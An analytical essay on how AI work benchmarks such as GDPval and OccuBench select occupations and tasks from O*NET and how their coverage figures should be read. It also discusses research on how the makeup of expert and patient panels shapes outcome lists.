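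The task statements are more useful, but they vary greatly in breadth. One statement for computer programmers covers writing, updating and maintaining software for purposes that range from tracking inventory to controlling equipment, which is most of the job. A statement for penetration testers covers only finding security weaknesses through penetration tests. Because each statement counts as one task, splitting or merging statements changes a test's coverage even if the test stays the same, as with the office administrator's email.

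O\*NET also gives one description for each occupation across the United States. According to the department's filing, the estimates should help users tell occupations apart but will not necessarily capture every difference between jobs in different industries. A pharmacist in a hospital and one in a high-street chain may therefore share a task list, although they spend their days differently. Differences between countries are greater still, since national laws determine what a nurse may prescribe or what an accountant must file.

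ESCO, the European Commission's classification of occupations and skills, is an alternative to O\*NET. It is available in many languages and links each occupation to essential and optional skills. But it has no equivalent of O\*NET's survey of how often people perform each task, so an evaluator would have to find task weights elsewhere.

### How GDPval chose 44 occupations

The most prominent AI evaluation built on O\*NET is OpenAI's GDPval. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe a selection in several steps:

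| Step | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose sectors | Keep those that contribute more than 5% of US GDP | 9 sectors |
| Sort occupations | Assign each to the sector that employs most of its members, and drop catch-all categories | 761 occupations |
| Check for digital work | Keep an occupation if digital tasks make up at least 60% of its weighted tasks | "Predominantly digital" occupations |
| Rank by pay | Take the five with the highest total wages in each sector | 44 occupations |
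| Write tasks | Have experienced professionals write 30 for each occupation | 1,320 tasks |

The nine sectors produce about 76% of GDP, and people in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The paper lists five occupations for each sector except retail, which has four.

To apply the digital test, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each O\*NET task as digital or not. They then gave each task a score from its average ratings, with each rating divided by the highest possible value:

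score = (frequency/7 + importance/5 + relevance/100) / 3

A hypothetical equipment-rental clerk shows how this works.

| Task | Frequency | Importance | Relevance | Score | Digital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter bookings | 6 | 4 | 90 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Prepare bills | 5 | 4 | 80 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Write the annual sales report | 1 | 3 | 60 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Inspect returned equipment | 5 | 4 | 80 | 0.77 | No |
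| Show customers how equipment works | 4 | 3 | 50 | 0.56 | No |

The digital tasks have a combined score of 2.07 out of 3.40, or 61%, so the clerk's occupation qualifies. Without the annual report, the share would be 55% and the occupation would fail. A task that the clerk performs once a year therefore determines whether the occupation qualifies, because the formula adds the ratings and O\*NET's frequency scale compresses large differences. The scale runs from "yearly or less" (1) to "hourly or more" (7), so an hourly task gets only seven times the frequency value of a yearly one. Averaging the ratings usually makes the gap in the total score even smaller.

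O\*NET had no task ratings for some occupations, including three of GDPval's 44: software developers, project management specialists, and financial and investment analysts. For these, the researchers counted how often each task appeared in the occupation's component lists, which gives every task the same weight if there is only one list. Software developers earn more in total than any other occupation in the professional services sector, so the missing ratings affect one of the occupations where AI matters most.

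Patwardhan and colleagues checked their measure against an established economic classification of work. As expected, occupations with a larger share of digital tasks scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. This supports using the measure to sort occupations in general, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o labelled each task correctly or that 60% is the right threshold.

### What the selection leaves out

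Some of GDPval's exclusions remove whole occupations. Construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants are among the sectors below the 5% threshold, and none of the 44 occupations is teaching. An occupation can contribute 30 tasks if 60% of its tasks are digital, but none if only 59% are. Ranking occupations by total wages favours those that are well paid or employ many people, but the researchers ranked them within each sector, so the cut-off varied widely. Concierges were included with total wages of $1.8 billion, while the last occupation included in professional services, project management specialists, had $109 billion.

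Other exclusions remove part of the work of an occupation that is in the benchmark:

- **Physical work:** every task must be possible on a computer.
- **Contact with people:** tasks that involve communication between individuals are out of scope.
- **Restricted information and tools:** the benchmark avoids tasks that need personal data or proprietary software.
- **Tacit knowledge:** it also avoids tasks that depend heavily on things people know from experience but seldom write down.
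- **Working out what to do:** the prompt supplies the full context, which a worker often has to find.
- **Short tasks:** an automated check flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work, and three-quarters of the final tasks take a professional at least two hours.

Registered nurses are one of the 44 occupations, and these exclusions remove much of what a nurse does during a shift, such as examining patients, giving medicines and talking to families. The exclusions can have a large effect even for occupations with less physical work. Suppose 60% of an occupation's weighted tasks are digital and, generously, that GDPval covers all of them. If a system succeeds on 90% of the digital tasks, its success rate across the whole job could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how it does on the other tasks.

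OpenAI tested how much the context in the prompts matters by shortening them to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts. The experiment used an earlier version of the tasks and a single model, since surpassed by newer ones, so the size of the drop may no longer apply. But it shows that a score on fully specified tasks can overstate how well a system would do the same work with the less detailed instructions an employee might get.

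Each occupation has 30 tasks, which also weights the occupations equally. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total, about 16% of the 44 occupations' wages, but have only 2.3% of the tasks, the same share as concierges. Equal numbers make it easier to compare occupations, but an average over all the tasks doesn't measure performance on $3 trillion worth of work. An evaluator could correct this by weighting each occupation's score by its wages or employment.

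### Coverage at different levels of detail

The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks based each one on their own work, then matched it to O\*NET statements for their occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues say the full set covers most of the work activities that O\*NET tracks for each occupation. They give exact figures only for a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI released publicly.

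| What is counted | Total | In the open subset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71.4% |
| General work activities | 41 | 26 | 63.4% |
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14.15% |

All three figures describe the same 220 test tasks, but a reader would think the subset covered most of the work from the first figure alone and very little of it from the last.

The paper labels the totals as the number in O\*NET, but 1,470 cannot be the number of tasks in the whole database, which has 18,838 task statements. It is probably the number for the 44 occupations, or about 33 tasks per occupation. The subset would cover 1.1% of all the statements in the database.

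A simple calculation shows how little it takes to cover most of the general work activities. Suppose that all 41 were equally large and that someone drew k task statements at random. The expected share of activities with at least one statement would be:

1 − (1 − 1/41)ᵏ

Drawing 41 statements, or 0.2% of the database, would cover 64% of the activities, about the same as GDPval's 63.4%. GDPval's subset includes five times as many statements without covering more activities, presumably because its exclusions rule out some of the 41 activities, such as operating vehicles.

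The 14.15% figure gives every statement the same weight, so coverage weighted by frequency would be higher if the writers chose tasks that people do often. O\*NET has the ratings needed to calculate this for most of the occupations, but the paper does not report the result. The figure also counts a statement as covered even if a test task involves only a small part of it.

The table also does not describe the full set of 1,320 tasks. If that set consisted of six batches like the open subset, each with an independent 14.15% chance of covering any given statement, it would cover 1 − (1 − 0.1415)⁶, or about 60%, of the 1,470 statements. Real coverage is probably lower, because professionals tend to think of the same familiar tasks and because some of the statements describe physical work. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of statements covered, since the task writers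 have already matched their tasks to O\*NET.

The full set was nearly large enough to give each of the 1,470 statements its own task, and large enough if at least 150 of them describe work that cannot be done on a computer. Evaluators who want high coverage could therefore reverse the procedure by drawing statements from O\*NET, with a higher chance of selection for frequent or important ones, and asking professionals to write a task for each. Some statements would produce dull tasks and others would be impossible to test, but a list of the untestable ones would be a useful record of what the evaluation does not cover.

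### Who judged the tasks to be representative

OpenAI also asked occupational experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how representative each task was of their occupation. The mean rating was 4.50 in the open subset and 4.43 in the full set, and the median was 5 in both. Most experts evidently thought the tasks resembled real work, though at least one task in the full set had a rating of 1.

Each rating concerns a single task, so thirty versions of the same typical spreadsheet could all deserve a 5 and still represent an accountant's job badly as a set. In educational testing terms, the ratings are evidence of domain relevance but not of domain representation. A mean of 4.50 is therefore compatible with covering 14.15% of the task statements.

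The reviewers also came from the pool of task writers. Fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks were accepted. OpenAI's researchers trained the writers whose tasks were consistently good as reviewers and promoted the best to lead reviewers, who helped choose further reviewers from the same pool. Each task had at least three human reviews and five on average, with revisions along the way.

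Using task writers as reviewers is a sensible way to maintain quality, because people who have written good tasks can usually recognise a vague instruction or a missing file. It is less suitable for checking whether the tasks are representative, because the reviewers had learned the same idea of a good GDPval task and came from a group that OpenAI had selected for strong careers and management experience. If the errors of five reviewers have a correlation of 0.5, their average rating is only as reliable as that of about 1.7 independent reviewers. The mean ratings may also be high because reviewers asked for changes until they were satisfied.

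OpenAI recruited additional experts, who had not written the tasks, to grade the finished work. It could have shown some of them all 30 tasks for their occupation and asked what share of an ordinary month's work the set represented and what was missing. Judging by MedHELM's survey of clinicians, the list of missing tasks would probably have been more useful than the percentage.

### Other evaluations that use occupations

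OccuBench, a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, covers some of the work GDPval leaves out. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OCCUBENCH* that evaluators cannot let an AI agent practise on a real emergency department or nuclear reactor, so OccuBench uses a language model to simulate the software a worker would use. The agent calls a tool, such as one that looks up a patient queue, and the simulator generates a consistent reply. OccuBench can therefore test long sequences of decisions, while GDPval tests finished documents.

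The benchmark has 382 test items in 100 scenarios, each matched to a real job such as triage nurse or customs officer. It covers many jobs, but only a small part of each. Its one triage scenario, for example, can support a claim about triage but not about the rest of a nurse's job. The design principles call for real jobs, a balance between fields, work that other benchmarks cannot test, and several steps per task. They don't consider how many people do a job or how often a task arises, so the scenarios are varied but are not a sample of the labour market.

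The researchers also selected tasks by difficulty, removing items that a model always or never solved and keeping the version of each remaining task with the lowest success rate. The average score therefore has the same limits as Xpertbench's. Because a language model generated both the tasks and the simulated workplace, any knowledge of a job that models lack is likely to be missing from the test.

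A benchmark from July 2026 applies occupational labels to material that has a quite different origin. For Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the source was teaching material from business schools. They took 615 questions from 238 case studies, with marking criteria based on the instructors' solutions, and mapped each question to O\*NET's work activities. Dividing their counts by the totals in release 31.0 gives the following coverage:

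| Level | Business cases | GDPval's open subset |
|---|---|---|
| General work activities (41) | 24 (59%) | 26 (63%) |
| Intermediate work activities (332) | 55 (17%) | Not reported |
| Detailed work activities (2,087) | 108 (5%) | Not reported |

At the general level, case questions written for business students cover almost as much of the database as tasks written by professionals in 44 occupations, including nursing and mechanical engineering. Coverage at this level is not much use for judging either test, because it barely separates them even though they are so different. At the detailed level, the case questions cover about 5% of the database, which is more plausible for a test of case analysis.

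The labels also don't show that anyone does the work a question asks for. One question asks for a Supreme Court opinion on a patent settlement between two drug companies. Almost nobody has to write such an opinion at work, though its reasoning may resemble the analysis that many professionals do, and a label can record that resemblance. Patel and colleagues use the labels to interpret the results by occupation, so someone in the occupation would need to confirm that the question represents something they do.

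The highest coverage figures come from the smallest set of tasks. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025) compares how people and AI agents carry out the same 16 tasks. The paper reports that these tasks cover 70.1% to 95.2% of employment, depending on the skill.

The researchers began with 18,796 O\*NET statements and kept 2,131 that involve using a computer, from 287 occupations. From these they identified five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimated that 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations involve these skills. They excluded communication and decision-making because they were studying agents that work alone. Then they chose two to four tasks for each skill, mostly from an existing benchmark whose tasks take place in a software company.

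To measure coverage, Wang and colleagues marked whether the tasks represented each occupation's requirements. They then divided the number of people employed in the covered occupations by the number employed in all occupations that use the skill. The unit of coverage is therefore a whole occupation and everyone in it. Consider three hypothetical occupations that all involve writing:

| Occupation | Workers | Writing tasks in O\*NET | Writing tasks matched by the test |
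|---|---|---|---|
| Financial managers | 600,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Personnel officers | 300,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Law clerks | 100,000 | 10 | 0 |

If one match is enough for an occupation to count as covered, the test covers 900,000 of 1 million workers, or 90% of employment. It covers 2 of the 30 writing tasks, or 7%. The paper does not specify how many of an occupation's requirements the test must match, but the standard can hardly be strict, because the study's only two writing tasks, a quarterly financial report and a job description for new graduates, cover at least 70.1% of employment in occupations that use writing. O\*NET's writing tasks also include drafting judicial opinions and preparing risk reports.

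Counting this way makes sense if an agent that can write a quarterly report can also write the other documents that these occupations need. Licensing exams rely on the same inference, but a count of employees is no evidence that it holds for AI systems. Wang and colleagues were mainly studying how agents work, for example whether they write a program where a person would use a mouse, and 16 varied tasks may be enough for that. Their employment figures show how many people have jobs that use the five skills in some form, but not what share of those people's work the agents could do.

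## How well existing benchmarks match the labour market

Researchers can also use an occupational database to identify which jobs the tasks in existing benchmarks belong to. Doing this for many benchmarks shows which kinds of work researchers test heavily and which they neglect.

### Linking benchmarks to jobs through abilities

Early attempts linked benchmarks to jobs through abilities such as memory or planning, assuming that progress on a benchmark helps with any work that needs the same abilities. Felten, Raj and Seamans used this approach in 2018. In *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (2020), Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues applied a version of it to 328 benchmarks, 14 cognitive abilities and 59 work tasks, such as reading memos and negotiating.

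Researchers from several disciplines marked the abilities essential to each work task. They repeated the exercise in the style of a Delphi panel to increase agreement. AI specialists did the same for the benchmarks. The team measured attention to each benchmark by counting documents about it in an online archive. Their model divides each benchmark's attention among the abilities it requires, then scores each work task by the average attention to the abilities that task requires.

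Suppose 80% of attention goes to a translation benchmark that needs only comprehension, and 20% to a video game that needs vision and planning. Comprehension then gets 0.8, and vision and planning get 0.1 each. Reading memos needs comprehension, so it scores 0.8. Organising other people's work needs planning and communication. Neither benchmark needs communication, so this task scores (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05.

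In the real data, the attention benchmarks received correlated very weakly with what jobs required. Reading and handling information scored highest, while physical work, selling and supervising scored low.

The OECD's project on AI and skills also compares abilities, and it produced the chapter in which Cohn and Hernández-Orallo had raters judge 36 benchmarks. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* explains that direct tests of AI are more objective than expert opinion but don't cover all the skills that matter at work. The project therefore also asked experts to judge what AI could do. Twelve of them rated it in 2022 on 13 tasks from occupational exams, such as moving a paralysed patient and summarising a set of emails.

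In June 2025 the OECD released indicators that rate AI on a five-level scale in nine domains, including social interaction and robotics. It has since compared these ratings with what occupations require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, AI's ratings most closely match the requirements of office and administrative support occupations.

All these methods, like the use of licensing exams to test AI systems, assume that abilities work the same way in people and machines. Experts warned the OECD that this assumption may not hold.

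### The audit of 43 agent benchmarks

Language models have made it practical to match benchmark tasks directly with descriptions of work, without using abilities as an intermediate step. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this for 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* The benchmarks all evaluate agents, which are systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser. They include GDPval, WebArena and SWE-bench, a test of fixing software faults.

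The team built two classifications from O\*NET. One divides work into 23 job families, such as management and legal work, then into occupations and 5,806 tasks that involve a computer. The other contains the 41 general work activities, which the team calls skills. The team used GPT-5 to list every part of both classifications that applied to each benchmark task.

To save money, the researchers mapped only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. They drew tasks from each large benchmark until further batches added few new categories, usually stopping at about 300. This is a sensible way to study coverage, but it changes how much each benchmark contributes. Three benchmarks make up 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the sample. The results therefore give most benchmarks about equal weight, whatever their size.

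The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Wang and colleagues count three versions of SWE-bench separately and exclude tests that ask for a single answer, including many in medicine. They acknowledge that such tests already cover parts of many neglected fields.

People checked a small part of the mapping. According to the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples, and agreement with the model was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for work activities. An appendix instead describes three graduate students who reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. In both accounts, the annotators judged labels the model had already chosen, which probably produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

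A check of ninety examples is enough to show that the mapping is usually reasonable, but too small to test rare categories. At the rate the study reports, the sample would include only about two management labels. The check therefore can't show how often the model misses management work, although one of the study's main findings is that benchmarks cover too little of it.

### Where the examples fall

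Wang and colleagues found that benchmark examples are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, mainly programming. Management accounts for only 1.4% of the examples, although they classify 88% of its work as digital. Legal work (70% digital) and architecture and engineering (71%) also get little coverage.

The table compares the examples with employment shares from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). The percentages for computing and office work use counts from *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, in which the education company DeepLearning.AI summarises the study.

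| Job family | Share of US employment | Share of benchmark examples | Examples relative to employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 3.4% | 45% | 13 times |
| Office and administrative support | 11.4% | 17% | 1.5 times |
| Management | 7.2% | 1.4% | 0.2 times |
| Architecture and engineering | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0.4 times |
| Legal | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.4 times |

Wang and colleagues give computing 7.6% of total employment, more than twice the official figure. They may have counted only digital work, since they also weighted employment by each occupation's share of digital tasks. Using the official figure makes the mismatch between benchmarks and the labour market larger.

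The 1.4% figure for management is less certain. DeepLearning.AI's summary lists 676 management examples, which is 3.5% of the study's 19,179. Even 3.5% is only half of management's share of employment.

The 45% for computing is 8,622 of 19,179 examples, not the share of benchmark tasks that consist of programming. The sample has only 10,288 tasks, so presumably one task can belong to several job families. The software and science benchmarks together supplied only 3,777 tasks, so either the model gave a computing label to many tasks from other benchmarks, such as web browsing, or the count includes several labels for the same task. The benchmarks probably do concentrate on computing, but how much depends on how the model labels ordinary work done on a computer.

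The 88% for management may also overstate the opportunity for AI agents. A language model had to label each O\*NET task as either digital or physical, with no category for dealing with people. Supervising staff and negotiating are not manual labour, so the model may have labelled such tasks digital even when they happen face to face.

The researchers found that benchmarks concentrate on two work activities, "getting information" and "working with computers", to which they attribute 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. They call the total less than 5%, although it is 5.5%. The measure is a bigger problem than this small error. If employment were divided evenly among the 41 activities, each would get 2.4%, so neither activity has a small share.

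Wang and colleagues calculate these percentages by weighting each occupation's employment by how important an activity is to it, then dividing the activity's total by the total for all 41 activities. As they point out, the results are not percentages of workers. Suppose importance ratings average 3 out of 5. An activity that every worker in the country rated 5 would still receive only 5/(41 × 3), or 4.1%. The low percentages are therefore not evidence that few people need these skills. The finding that benchmarks neglect interaction with other people is more useful, because O\*NET rates such activities as important in many jobs.

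### What 56.5% coverage means

Together, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain classification and 85.4% of the skill classification. Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of all paths through a classification that the benchmarks' examples reach. Each full path in the domain classification ends at an individual task, so 56.5% seems to mean about 3,280 of the 5,806 computer-based tasks.

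The figures appear to come from a much coarser count. The overall figures are 13/23 and 35/41, whose denominators match the numbers of job families and work activities. Every benchmark's domain figure is a multiple of 1/23, and 40 of the 43 skill figures are multiples of 1/41. The other three are 44.4%, 33.3% and 22.2%, or 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. They are apparently based on the nine broader groups into which O\*NET sorts the activities, so they are not comparable with the other 40.

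The smallest benchmark in the study, the Remote Labor Index, supports this reading. It tests freelance projects, and the nine it contributed have a domain coverage of 21.7%. If that were a share of the 5,806 computer-based tasks, each project would have to cover about 140 of them on average. It is much more plausible that 21.7% means five of the 23 job families.

Coverage of 56.5% means the model found at least one example in 13 of the 23 job families. One question about a contract would be enough to count all legal work as covered. GDPval's open subset has 47.8% coverage by this measure, although the 208 task statements it covers are at most 3.6% of the computer-based tasks in the study.

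### How much the mapping can be trusted

Two teams classified the 220 tasks in GDPval's open subset, which gives a rough check on the mapping. Patwardhan and colleagues found 26 of the 41 work activities in them (63.4%), and Wang and colleagues found 24 (58.5%). The totals are close, but the two lists could share as few as nine activities or as many as 24. Comparing the lists would show where the teams disagree.

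Job families allow a better check, because GDPval names the occupation for each task. Its 44 occupations belong to 13 families in the official classification, but the model identified only 11. Some of this gap may be reasonable disagreement, since a police supervisor's memo could also count as office work. But if GDPval alone covers 13 families, adding a biology benchmark such as LAB-Bench, also in the study, would bring the total to at least 14. The 56.5% figure for all the benchmarks is therefore probably too low.

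Mapping errors can also make coverage too high, because one wrong label is enough to count a category as covered. Suppose a model assigns 10,000 labels and 1% of them are wrong, scattered evenly over the 41 activities. An activity that no benchmark really tests would have a 92% chance of receiving at least one of the 100 wrong labels:

1 − (1 − 1/41)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92

Real errors tend to fall in related categories, so the effect would be smaller, but a mapping that is 99% accurate can still give a poor estimate of coverage. Requiring several examples for each category and having people check the rare ones would make the estimate more reliable.

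The rule for what counts as a match can matter even more. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities and found benchmarks for only 24; the other 17 were physical or managerial. Wang and colleagues found 35 of the activities using less than a tenth as many benchmarks. Hudson classified whole benchmarks by what they mainly measure, while in Wang and colleagues' study GPT-5 listed every activity relevant to each task. Hudson's rule can also be generous, since it counts MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, towards "judging the qualities of objects, services, or people".

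### Convenience and the case for coding

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers choose what to test mainly for convenience, favouring fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. This is plausible, and Bean and colleagues' review found that more than a quarter of benchmarks used convenience sampling. But Wang and colleagues infer this motive from which fields the benchmarks cover. Researchers may also test programming because they understand it or because programmers were early users of agents. Seeing whether benchmarks also favour other easily checked work, such as reconciling accounts, would help separate these explanations.

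One defence of the emphasis on coding is that the skill carries over to other work. Wang and colleagues accept that agents can use software to do tasks in many fields, and DeepLearning.AI's summary describes software engineering as an incubator for other uses of agents. This is a good reason to develop coding agents, but coding scores can't be used as evidence about other jobs without showing that they predict performance there.

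*JobBench* applies the same kind of marking to different occupations. Its results suggest that performance on computing tasks carries over in part to management tasks, but not well enough for a computing score to replace a test of management. Across eight Claude models running in the same software, the correlation between the two scores is 0.80. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 on computing (35.9 to 31.9) and much lower on management (18.1 to 30.7). The main set has only 65 tasks, so chance may explain some of this reversal. The computing tasks also include work other than programming.

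Automatic checking is a stronger reason for benchmarks to focus on programming, because broad coverage is of little use if evaluators can't tell good work from bad. Program tests are far cheaper than expert grading and give the same result every time. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert over an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automated grader's judgements matched theirs 66% of the time.

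Automatic checks can miss serious mistakes. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could change established facts from the source data and still pass every test. One task was to write a program that uploads a list of users. Its six tests checked that the program ran and saved a non-empty file in the right place, but none compared the file with the original list. The fact that a task can be checked automatically is a good reason to choose it only when the checks cover the result a user needs.

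### Whether employment is the right standard

A set of benchmarks that matched US employment would be an odd test of software agents, because more than a third of it would concern food service, transport, production, construction, repairs, cleaning and farming. Weighting by employment would also ignore differences in pay and in how much harm a mistake could do.

Management is still underrepresented in benchmarks when fields are compared by total wages. By DeepLearning.AI's figures, managers earn a total of $1,326 billion a year and computing workers $564 billion, but even on the higher count, management has less than a twelfth as many benchmark examples as computing.

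JobBench chooses tasks according to what workers would like to automate, using a survey in which over 1,500 workers rated each of their duties. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts in reference materials, so JobBench asks agents to reconcile water-quality records from different years. JobBench criticises benchmarks that select tasks by economic value, but it also used total wages to choose among occupations where the desire for automation was high. Its standard suits developers who want to build tools that workers would welcome, but it is less suitable for estimating how AI will affect employment, because employers may automate duties that workers would rather keep.

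The right weights therefore depend on what someone wants to conclude, but the number of tasks in each job family doesn't have to match those weights. A 1,000-task test that matched employment shares would have only eight legal tasks, too few for a reliable legal score. Evaluators could instead include enough tasks from every relevant job family to score each one reliably, report those scores, and average them using weights based on employment, wages or another standard. Reweighting can correct for too many programming tasks, but not for work the test leaves out.

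New benchmarks are filling some of the gaps. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 tasks that extend GDPval's coverage from 44 occupations to 80, and states that they are not a GDP-weighted sample. Weights are easy to add later. The small number of tasks is a bigger limitation, because the 36 new occupations have at most 2.3 tasks each on average. If a system's success varied between tasks as much as the model's did in the earlier comparison with a nurse, its average over two tasks would have a standard error of 21 percentage points.

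## Whose judgment decides what is covered

The same list of tasks can produce different tests depending on whether evaluators weight the tasks by employment, wages or workers' wishes. People have to choose those weights, as well as write the list and rate the tasks on it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argues that AI evaluation has few shared ways to let experts in a field, or the people AI affects, define what a test measures. Clinicians and teachers are often well placed to notice how AI affects people, but they may lack the technical skills to build a benchmark, so the decisions fall largely to people who have those skills.

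### What each group is placed to know

At least seven groups could help decide what a test of hospital pharmacists' work should cover.

| Group | What it is well placed to judge | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists now in the job | What they did this week and how often | Rare emergencies |
| Senior pharmacists | Which mistakes are serious and how they happen | Steps they carry out without thinking |
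| Managers | Where delays and costs arise | Informal work that never reaches a report |
| Patients | Whether they understood the advice and could follow it at home | Checks that happen out of their sight |
| AI researchers | What a test can measure and where models tend to fail | What the job consists of |
| The developer who pays | What the product is for and what customers request | Tasks that would show the product in a bad light |
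| Public bodies | Legal duties, and patterns in incidents across many hospitals | Daily routine in any one hospital |

These groups also need different things from a score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes engineers who use evaluations to find errors, buyers who use them to choose a model, and operators and regulators who want to know whether a system is ready for use. An engineer might drop a task that every model does well, because it reveals no errors. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would want to keep the task if pharmacists do it every day.

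### How membership changes a panel's ratings

Medical researchers have studied the effect of panel membership more closely than AI evaluators have. The largest experiment discussed here is *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007), which analysed ratings by 346 clinicians in England. The clinicians were in 20 groups. Half of the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and half also included mental health specialists. The clinicians rated 64 statements, from 1 to 9, on whether a treatment such as cognitive behavioural therapy or antidepressants was a good option for a patient with chronic fatigue, back pain or irritable bowel syndrome. They then saw their group's ratings, and most groups met to discuss them. Finally, the clinicians rated the statements again in private.

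Profession made a larger difference than age or sex. For chronic fatigue syndrome, GPs initially rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than specialists did, relative to their group's median, and antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. A gap of 1.2 points could decide whether an item reaches a threshold of 7. The professions still differed in the second round. After allowing for each person's initial rating, specialists moved 0.12 points further towards cognitive behavioural therapy than GPs did. Fewer than one in ten of the clinicians invited took part, so the exact figures may not hold for either profession as a whole.

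The pattern also appears outside mental health. *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers 22 studies that compared participants within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Practitioners who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence about which characteristics matter apart from specialty. They prefer panels that mix specialties because such panels can consider a wider range of opinions.

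A small panel can represent its own profession well. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) found that practising doctors agreed with an expert panel on most of the situations in which a patient should have coronary angiography (an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries) after a heart attack. But doctors in New York and those employed by health maintenance organisations, which combine insurance and care, considered the examination less appropriate than other doctors did. The study supports using experienced doctors to represent doctors, but it doesn't show that they can represent nurses or patients.

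### What changed when patients took part

A core outcome set is a minimum list of results that every trial of a condition should measure. Choosing one is like choosing tasks for a test, because whatever the list omits may go unmeasured. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that lists chosen by researchers may reflect the needs of academia or industry rather than what matters to patients.

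In *The importance of stakeholder selection in core outcome set development*, Avery, Chalmers and colleagues (2015) asked patients, nurses and doctors to rate the same 68 items. The table shows how many items each group considered essential.

| Items | 115 patients | 17 nurses | 52 doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 53 (78%) | 47 (69%) | 26 (38%) |
| Outcomes that patients report themselves | 23 (61%) | 31 (80%) | 8 (21%) |
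| Adverse events | All | 12 (46%) | 15 (58%) |

A list chosen by the doctors would have been half as long as the patients' list. Some of that gap may exist only because patients gave higher ratings in general. But that cannot explain the difference between patients and nurses, because the nurses endorsed more of the patient-reported outcomes and fewer of the adverse events than the patients did. Nurses know patients well, but on this evidence they could not answer for them. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 17 nurses.

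Webbe, Duffy and colleagues (2019) recruited 414 people for *Core outcomes in neonatology* to choose which outcomes research on newborn babies in hospital should measure. In the first round, the average ratings of parents and former patients correlated at 0.83 with those of nurses and therapists, but at only 0.51 with those of doctors. The correlation between doctors and researchers was 0.96, so adding researchers to a panel of doctors would have brought in almost no new priorities.

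The final set had 12 outcomes. Comparing it with each group's ten highest-rated outcomes in the last round gives the following:

| Group | Top-ten outcomes in the final set | Top-ten outcomes left out |
|---|---|---|
| Parents and former patients | 6 | Bonding with the baby, pain, suffering, parental involvement |
| Nurses and therapists | 7 | Pain, suffering, bonding with the baby |
| Doctors | 9 | Ability to walk |
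| Researchers | 9 | Breast feeding |

The selection rule helps explain why the large number of parents did not have more influence. To reach the provisional list after the survey, an outcome had to pass a version of the 70/15 rule, which requires many high ratings and few low ones, in every group separately. Any one group could keep an outcome off the list. A meeting of 16 people, five of them parents or former patients, then voted on the listed outcomes and on others that had narrowly missed. An outcome needed 12 votes, so the five could together block one but needed seven more votes to add one.

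Parents were also the most likely to drop out. Of the 244 parents and former patients who started the survey, 53 (22%) completed the last round, compared with 59 of 83 doctors (71%). Webbe and colleagues checked whether this had distorted the results and found only two outcomes whose status might have changed. Participants at the meeting discussed both. They also considered whether every trial could feasibly record each outcome, which may have counted against some of the parents' priorities. The set is a minimum, so researchers can still measure pain.

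Asking patients for ideas does not guarantee that any will be kept. *Methodology in core outcome set (COS) development* (Remus, Smith and Wuytack, 2021) describes interviews with 15 women who had pelvic girdle pain, which is common in pregnancy. The interviews produced 23 outcomes, eight of which were missing from the published research. Four of those eight reached the preliminary list, but none was among the final five outcomes. Only one of the 11 people at the deciding meeting attended as a patient, although five others had had the condition. The makeup of the meeting may explain the result, or published studies may already have included the most important outcomes.

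Patients had a clearer effect at Outcome Measures in Rheumatology (OMERACT), an international body that sets standards for what trials of rheumatic disease should measure. In *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, Kirwan and de Wit (2011) report that patients have taken part in its conferences as equal partners since 2002. Their involvement led OMERACT to add fatigue to its core set for rheumatoid arthritis, and many trials now measure it. Kirwan and de Wit are insiders who drew partly on their own experience of OMERACT, but the addition of fatigue is on record.

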